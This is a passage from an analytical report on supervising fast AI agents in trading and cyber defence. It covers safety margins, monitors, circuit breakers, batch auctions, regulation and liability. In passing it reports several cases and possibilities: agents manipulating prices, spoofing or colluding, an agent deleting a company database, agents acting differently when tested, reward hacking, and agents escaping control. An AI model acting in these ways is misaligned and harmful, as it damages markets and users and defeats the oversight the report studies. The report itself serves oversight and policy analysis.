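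The adaptive method also reacts late, because the defender learns that a server has been compromised one step after it happens. With one decision every 30 seconds, as on the cyber range, that delay would be longer than the 27 seconds that the fastest intruder recorded by CrowdStrike took to move to another machine. A patient intruder who triggers no alert would never cause the switch. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest responding to early signs of compromise instead, which would probably mean more false alarms.

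### Choosing which decisions a person sees

If people can't review every decision an agent makes, software can try to pick out the ones that matter most. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) do this with safety margins in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*. A safety margin is the number of random actions an agent could take in a row before it would probably lose more reward than its operators can accept.

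To measure a margin, the researchers simulate the agent from a given moment and record its reward, then repeat the simulation many times with its next n actions replaced by random ones. If one random action loses 2 points on average, three lose 6 and four lose 15, and the operators can accept a loss of 10, the margin is about three actions. The full method uses the spread of losses as well as the average. These simulations are too slow to run live, so the researchers work out in advance how the margins relate to a quick estimate, such as the difference in expected reward between the agent's usual policy and one bad move. The deployed agent calculates only the estimate and looks up the margin in a table.

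In the Atari game *Beamrider*, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins could have prevented up to 47% of the agent's losses, according to earlier work that Woods and colleagues cite. If losses were spread evenly, a random 5% of decisions would cover about 5% of them. But more than half the losses lay outside the reviewed decisions, and the 47% figure depends on the reviewer making the right choice.

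Whether reviewing 5% of decisions is manageable depends on how often the agent acts. That rate means about 12 reviews in a trading year for an agent that decides once a day, one every ten minutes for a network defender that acts every 30 seconds, and 50 a second for a trading agent that acts every millisecond. Woods and colleagues emphasise decisions that take hours or days.

The method also identifies moments when a few mistakes would greatly reduce the agent's reward. A small bias repeated over thousands of trades creates no such moment, so every decision could have a wide safety margin while the losses add up. Because the margin measures lost reward, an agent that earns its reward by manipulating prices would appear safe.

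### Monitors and false alarms

Partnership on AI judges how much an agent needs automated failure detection by the stakes, how hard its actions are to undo, and its affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more ways than one that follows a fixed procedure. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, so the deletion at PocketOS would have called for the strongest checks.

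The organisation warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Its summary gives no false-alarm rate, and measured rates for whole systems are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from the cyber-range tests, where false alerts were more than three times as common as in the better RL agent's training. Those alerts came from network sensors, not from a monitor watching the agent, but they show that a rate assumed in training can be too low.

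Even a very accurate monitor isn't enough by itself for a fast agent. If the monitor wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, a trading agent that acts every millisecond would set off 23,400 false alarms per trading day, or one a second. If the monitor halted the agent only after three flagged actions in a row, false halts would fall to about one every 43 trading days, and a necessary halt would come two milliseconds later. This assumes that the errors are independent. In an unusual market, thousands of harmless actions in a row might look suspicious, and the monitor would halt the agent just when it might need to reduce a position.

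### Bursts and slow accumulation

Few of these safeguards work equally well against a sudden burst of harm and a gradual build-up:

| Safeguard | Fast burst | Slow accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained RL | Helps only if training included similar bursts | Can limit the total, if the cost score includes the harm |
| Run-time shield | Strong for harms that a simple rule can define | Needs running totals, and a probabilistic guarantee weakens over time |
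| MONA | Can't stop one, but may remove the incentive | Discourages multi-step plans, but not errors within each step |
| Interruptibility | Doesn't shorten intervention time | Keeps repeated interruptions from distorting what the agent learns |
| Policy shaping | Reacts a step late in its adaptive form | Lets operators change priorities, but must first detect the harm |
| Safety margins | Selects too many decisions for a person to review | Misses small errors that add up |
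| Failure detection | Can halt the agent automatically if false alarms are rare | Needs long records and a reliable idea of normal behaviour |

A shield that enforces plain caps is the simplest and best tool for a burst in a trading system. Caps can't cover everything a language-model agent might do, but a rule that delays every deletion by 48 hours would cover one of the worst possible actions.

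There is much less evidence on harms that accumulate slowly. The robot tests lasted at most 1,000 steps per episode and the network tests 500, so neither could reveal a fault that takes months to build up. A shield that tracks running totals could catch a gradual loss if that loss is included in the totals. Harm to other traders is less likely to be included, and detecting it may require an exchange's or regulator's records of trading across many firms.

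## Safeguards imposed by exchanges, regulators and law

A firm has more reason to limit its own losses than to limit the harm its agent does to other traders. Exchanges and regulators try to limit that harm. Most of their rules for fast markets were responses to accidents with ordinary software, and they apply to an order whether it came from a person, a rule-based program or a neural network.

### Rules already in force

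In the US, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange. Their software must block any order that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit or the broker's capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. These are the simple caps that suit fast agents best, but requiring them by law doesn't guarantee that they work. The rule had applied to brokers for more than a year when Knight Capital's router sent out millions of unwanted trades. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the $460 million the firm had already lost.

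The EU has more detailed rules on how firms build their algorithms. Its main law on securities markets, MiFID II, and a detailed regulation under it, RTS 6, have applied since 2018. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then release it with preset limits on its orders and positions. It must have a kill function that can cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders at once. It must also cap how many times a strategy can repeat before the system shuts off and stays off until a staff member restarts it.

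Some of these duties fit a learned policy poorly. Firms must test again before a substantial update, but an agent that learns from every trade changes thousands of times a day, and RTS 6 sets no limit on how far its behaviour can drift before it needs a new test. The compulsory stress tests run twice the busiest message traffic of the past six months through a firm's systems. They show whether the systems can handle the load, but not how a policy would trade in a crash.

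US exchanges also use price bands, which stop a share from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, a large company's shares can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Exchanges halt trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

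| Safeguard | Trigger | What happens | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trade checks (US and EU) | An order breaks a preset limit | Software blocks the order | Before it reaches the exchange |
| Monitoring alerts (EU) | Signs of disorderly trading | Staff receive an alert | Within 5 seconds |
| Kill function (EU) | Staff decide to use it | The firm cancels its unexecuted orders | At once, after the decision |
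| Price bands (US) | Usually 5% or 10% from the recent average | No trades outside the band, then a 5-minute pause | At once for the band, 15 seconds for the pause |
| Market-wide halt (US) | A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Automatic |
| Market-wide closure (US) | A fall of 20% | Trading stops for the day | Automatic |

The pre-trade checks and price bands work at machine speed, but the EU's alerts are slower. The faulty agent in the earlier example, which loses $5,000 a second, would lose $25,000 in the five seconds before anyone received an alert. A kill function cancels only orders that haven't traded yet, so it would have left Knight holding the billions of dollars' worth of shares it had already bought.

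Price bands can fail to stop slow price moves, because the recent average they are set around moves with the price. If an agent's selling pushes a share down by 0.5% a minute, the price is never much more than 2% below that average, and the share can fall by 26% in an hour without triggering a trading pause.

### What a halt can and can't stop

In the earlier example of 220 agents that sell as prices fall, each fall is 1.1 times the one before. After six falls, the market is down 7.7%. This takes less than a tenth of a second if the agents respond every 10 milliseconds, and a halt at 7% then stops trading for 15 minutes. But if nothing has changed when trading resumes, three more falls take the market past 13%, and another three take it past 20%. The halt helps only if people use the 15 minutes to find buyers or switch off the agents.

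In China, the pause seems to have changed very little. A circuit breaker introduced in January 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market hit the first threshold, reopened and reached the second within minutes. The same thing happened even faster on 7 January, and regulators suspended the system that night. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly. Investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the circuit breaker may have hastened a fall that would have happened anyway.

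The US halts of March 2020 went better. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days, triggering a halt each time, but it never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt on the same day. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and other firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the group was judging its own members' system, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without halts. The Federal Reserve and other authorities also announced emergency measures that month, which may also have calmed the market.

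Pausing trading in single shares can cause problems when other prices depend on them. On 24 August 2015, US markets fell sharply at the open, and price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to an SEC staff research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and its price normally stays close to the basket's value because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With many shares paused or not yet open, those traders couldn't tell what the baskets were worth. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings, which triggered more pauses. The S&P 500 fell by about 5% at worst, so the market-wide halt wasn't triggered. Exchanges later changed how they reopen shares, so that a pause can continue until buy and sell orders match at a price within set limits.

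In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order records to measure the effects of pausing trading in a single share. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped prices adjust to news, but volatility and spreads were higher afterwards than they would have been without a pause. An agent that resumes trading after a pause therefore faces conditions that may be rare in its training data, when mistakes cost more than usual.

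### Selling early to avoid being trapped

A halt can also bring forward the selling it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a share trades at 94 and trading will halt if it falls to 93. A trader who waits expects to get 96 if there is no halt, but 88 if there is one. Selling at 94 is better whenever the chance of a halt is above 25%. Each early sale also makes a halt more likely, so if a few nervous traders raise the chance from 20% to 30%, selling becomes the better choice for everyone else too.

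In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found such an effect in a mathematical model, where the mere existence of a circuit breaker raises volatility and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. The real-world evidence is mixed. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan's stock exchange, which then barred trades more than 7% above or below the previous close. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence for a similar effect near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash, was weak.

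March 2020 was a poor test of the theory because, on three of the four days when trading halted, traders had almost no time to see the halt coming and rush to trade before it. Bad news had arrived overnight, and the market had fallen 7% within about five minutes of opening. On 16 March, the fall took one second.

It's unclear whether RL agents would learn to do so. Between 1988 and 2020, US market-wide halts happened on only five days, far too few for an agent to learn from by trial and error. Pauses in single shares are much more common. An agent trained in a simulator could experience thousands of halts of either kind, but they would be only as realistic as the simulated traders.

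### Slowing the market itself

Another approach is to remove the reward for being fast. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on exchanges handling orders one at a time. Suppose five equally fast traders watch a share, and one is a market maker with an offer to sell. News adds 10 cents to the share's value. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while the other four try to buy at the old price, so it loses the race four times out of five. If 20 ordinary investors trade for each such race, the market maker must charge each of them about 0.4 cents a share to cover its losses. Faster equipment doesn't reduce this cost if all five traders buy it.

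Their data fit this account. They compared a futures contract on the S&P 500 with a fund that tracks the same index, and looked for moments when one price had moved and the other hadn't. The typical opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one barely changed.

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, then trade them all at a single price where supply meets demand. A trader with a head start of 0.1 milliseconds would benefit only when news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of an interval, or one time in 1,000. Even then, the four rivals would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up towards the share's new value.

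Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) tested batch auctions with people in a laboratory market in *Experiments in high-frequency trading*. Under batch auctions, participants spent less on speed and traded less often at others' expense, and investors paid lower costs. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) analyzed London Stock Exchange messages and estimated that ending these speed races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They calculated that figure from existing trades, since London has not switched to batch auctions.

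Experience at real exchanges is less encouraging. Taiwan's exchange ran batch auctions for years before moving to continuous trading in March 2020. Cboe, an exchange operator, runs auctions lasting up to 100 milliseconds in Europe, but alongside continuous markets. If one exchange batches its orders while others trade continuously, prices elsewhere keep moving during the interval, and a market maker can't be sure of hedging a trade it hasn't yet made. An exchange that switched to batch auctions alone could lose business even if everyone would gain from switching together.

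Batch auctions would make agents only modestly easier to supervise. If auctions ran every 100 milliseconds, a supervisor who needs ten seconds to react would miss 100 rounds of trading, instead of 10,000 actions by an agent that acts every millisecond. The 220 agents in the herding example would take 0.6 seconds to push the market down by more than 7%, which is still too fast for a person to intervene. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 would also plan 100 seconds ahead instead of one second, unless its designers lowered γ. Batch auctions also don't rule out the magnet effect, which Cho and colleagues found in Taiwan while its market was using them.

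### Guardrails for a market full of agents

Central bankers have begun to ask what to do if agents take over much more trading. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, argued that relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She said regulators should therefore ask whether agents' actions can be observed and contained across the financial system, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She suggested exploring market-wide guardrails that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, and agent objectives that take public policy into account. These are ideas to study, partly through Project Logos, and the Bank of England has not proposed them as rules.

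A kill switch for AI trading would have to identify which orders come from AI. EU rules already require firms to label orders with the algorithm responsible, which would let an exchange block one firm's faulty program. The labels would help less if the fault were in a language model shared by 50 firms, because each firm's algorithm has its own label. Blocking all AI orders at once could also leave the market with few offers to buy or sell, as firms' withdrawals did in the Flash Crash.

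Adding public aims to an agent's reward would change its incentives before any harm occurred. The earlier plan of paying to push up a price and profiting later was worth +0.36 points at γ = 0.999. Subtracting 0.4 points from the reward for moving the price would reduce the plan's value to −0.04, and the agent would reject it. The penalty would also apply to honest trades that move the price, such as buying after good news, and markets depend on these trades to make prices accurate.

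It would be harder to set a charge for herding. In the example with 220 agents, each agent's sales after a 1% fall lower the price by only 0.005%. No single agent does noticeable harm, so the charge would have to reflect what all the others are likely to do at the same time.

Breeden also wants central banks to use AI agents for supervision, possibly with a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system. A regulator could use the copy to test for collusion by forcing one trader to cheat on the others, which it can't do in a real market. The copy would be informative only if it contained the firms' actual policies, or something very close to them, and firms guard their policies. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test could also mislead the regulator.

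For attacks on computer networks, Breeden puts more weight on recovery. She asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing. She also points to a Ukrainian programme from 2022 as a model for letting one bank take over another's basic functions in a crisis. These measures would help after an attack or after a learned defence agent had shut down the wrong machines, and they could be used before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

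### What the Bank decided in November

The Bank of England's latest *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) is more cautious than Breeden's speech. It concludes that the risk of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions will grow as they do more complex work with less human involvement. It calls for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The committee doesn't expect these measures to prevent all disruption, and it wants the financial system to be able to contain disruption and recover.

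These recommendations fit coding and cybersecurity agents better than trading agents. Access controls could have stopped the agent at PocketOS from deleting a database, but an agent that manipulates prices uses only the access its firm meant it to have. According to Business Quarter, the committee wants safeguards to grow as agents gain authority, and it also recognised that harm could occur even when each system works as intended. Testing one agent at a time would miss that kind of harm.

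A separate UK regime lets regulators oversee "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. These could include providers of AI models. The Bank of England judged that this regime would address only some of the risks from advanced AI. From March 2027, firms will have to report more about the outside suppliers they depend on, which should make it easier to see how many firms rely on the same ones.

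International guidance also focuses on individual firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, they cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. Good practice at each firm would reduce ordinary failures like Knight's but would do less to prevent herding, because well-managed firms can still all sell at the same time.

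### Hall's recommendations

Hall made more specific suggestions in the 2024 speech that introduced Val and Flo. The first was that firms should train trading agents extensively, test them in simulated markets with other agents, and keep them within tight limits on risk and losses. Managers should watch for erratic behaviour and have a kill switch. He also mentioned a safer alternative that he understood firms were already using, in which deep learning finds trading signals and a simpler, more predictable program acts on them.

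Hall's second recommendation is to train agents to follow the rule book. He takes the idea from Anthropic, which trained a language model to judge its own answers against a written set of principles. Regulators or exchanges could require a trading agent to learn their rules in a similar way, though Hall thinks each firm would have to adapt the method to its own models. He adds that the agent needs to value following the rules, since an agent that values only avoiding detection would behave well only when someone is watching. The reward-hacking experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* give a reason to doubt that this training would work, because the belief that researchers taught their models didn't control what the models learned from RL. Teaching an agent a rule book may likewise affect its statements more than its behavior.

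Hall's third recommendation is a new kind of stress test. Ordinary tests check whether a firm would survive a given shock. Hall wants testers to search for small price changes that would flip an agent's behaviour, and for hidden tendencies to make a shock worse. He wants testers to repeat the tests, because an agent may lose what it learned or change in response to its rivals. These tests would suit RL agents much better than the message-traffic tests in RTS 6. But if an agent responds to 20 market measures, each of which can be high, normal or low, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, so testers can't rule out trouble even if their search finds none.

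### The dispute over waiting

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and other authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud providers under the critical third parties regime by the end of the year.

The Bank rejected the description in April. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, pointed to years of work, including principles for managing model risk, a regular survey of firms, and talks with industry. She argued that existing regulation is flexible because it sets outcomes for firms to achieve, whatever technology they use. The Bank agreed that stress tests are useful and described work on AI scenarios and simulated trading agents, but it didn't commit to the dedicated exercise the MPs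 had requested. The government had not yet designated any critical third parties.

Both sides have a point. Rules that apply to any technology have advantages in fast markets. A cap on orders works without anyone deciding whether a program counts as AI, and a regulation written around today's agents might not fit next year's. The Bank also found no sign that firms were using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system.

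Some of the Bank's evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Breeden reports that many firms and others who answered a 2022 consultation saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. But rules that don't get in the way of careful firms may still fail to stop a careless one, or to stop many careful firms from causing a crash together. Regulated firms also have an interest in telling their regulator that no new rules are needed.

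Waiting matters more if regulators are slow to act. After the Flash Crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced temporary single-share trading pauses within weeks, but the current price bands took until 2013. MiFID II took more than six years from proposal to application. A regulator can adjust an existing circuit breaker fairly quickly, but building a new way to test learning agents would take much longer, which is an argument for starting before firms need it.

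Commons reported that Hall told the Treasury Committee the Bank would tend to raise anything worrying with the firms involved first, and then speak to regulators. This informal approach suits a risk that builds up over months, but during a sudden crash only the limits already in place would matter.

### Liability when nobody intended the harm

Many laws against market abuse depend on the trader's intent. In the US, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it before it traded, and the main law against manipulating share prices also depends on the trader's purpose. Investigators could show Navinder Sarao's intent partly because he had described it in emails to software developers. An RL agent that learned to spoof would leave no such emails, and its developers might have trained it only to make a profit.

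European law relies less on intent than US law does. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, and the UK's version of it, trading that gives a false or misleading signal about a price can count as manipulation even if nobody meant to mislead. Regulators can fine the firm, though criminal charges generally require intent. If an agent bought gradually to push up a price and then sold in one block, a European regulator could focus on how the trades affected the price. A US prosecutor would probably need evidence of what the people behind the agent intended.

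That evidence could give developers a reason not to test. If a developer releases an agent after seeing it manipulate prices in a simulator, the test results help prove that the developer knew. Skipping the test avoids creating that proof, although recklessness can be enough under some US rules. Duties to test, like those in RTS 6, reduce this problem by making it an offence in itself to skip the test. Similarly, under the market access rule, the SEC only had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate, not that Knight meant to flood the market.

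Hall would place responsibility on the manager who chooses to use the agent. If a complex model behaved differently from the simple explanation its manager relied on, the manager would be responsible, because they could have chosen a simpler model. This gives managers a reason to be careful without requiring anyone to decide what a neural network intended. But it works best when investigators can trace harm to one firm. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee sees unresolved questions about liability and compensation even for ordinary transactions by agents, including how to establish which system started a transaction and whose authority it had.

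The law leaves a larger gap for collusion. US and EU competition law generally require an agreement or some form of coordination between firms. Sellers who keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut usually break no law. Punishing undercutting, as the Q-learning sellers did, would therefore probably be legal if real firms' programs did it independently. Arranging prices in messages, as the vending-machine agents did, would be much easier to prosecute.

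In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) proposes a legal ban on pricing programs with certain properties, such as a tendency to punish rivals for cutting prices. Courts could test a program by feeding it different rival prices and recording its responses. Tran and Yu's experiments with forced price cuts show that such tests can work. But a ban on programs that punish price cuts would not cover high prices that come from poor learning.

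### Laws that aren't about finance

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them, stop them safely and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

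Even then, the Act won't cover most of the agents that act fastest. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not trading. The list also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A bank's loan model would therefore need human oversight under the Act, while its trading agent and the agent defending its network generally wouldn't.

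Cohen and colleagues argue in *Science* that tests can't establish the safety of highly capable long-term planners, and they propose a much stricter approach. Regulators would estimate the computing power and other resources needed to build a dangerously capable agent of this kind, and forbid developers from using that much to build one. An ordinary licence lets a developer proceed after passing a test, but this ban would have no such exception. Developers would also have to report on the systems they build and how they train them.

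The proposal would ban some agents that would have been safe. It would also be hard to enforce in borderline cases. Most of the resources behind a language-model agent go into the base model, and a developer can later add RL over long tasks with relatively few more. A threshold based only on the later training would therefore exclude such agents, while one that included the base model's resources could cover almost any use of a leading model that involved planning.

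A rule on long-term planning agents that applies only above a resource threshold would have little effect on most trading agents. The threshold is meant for systems that could escape human control, and a small network that learns from prices uses far too few resources to cross it. Regulators would also have to define "long-term" in clock time rather than steps, and an agent that plans only a second ahead could still bankrupt its firm within a morning.
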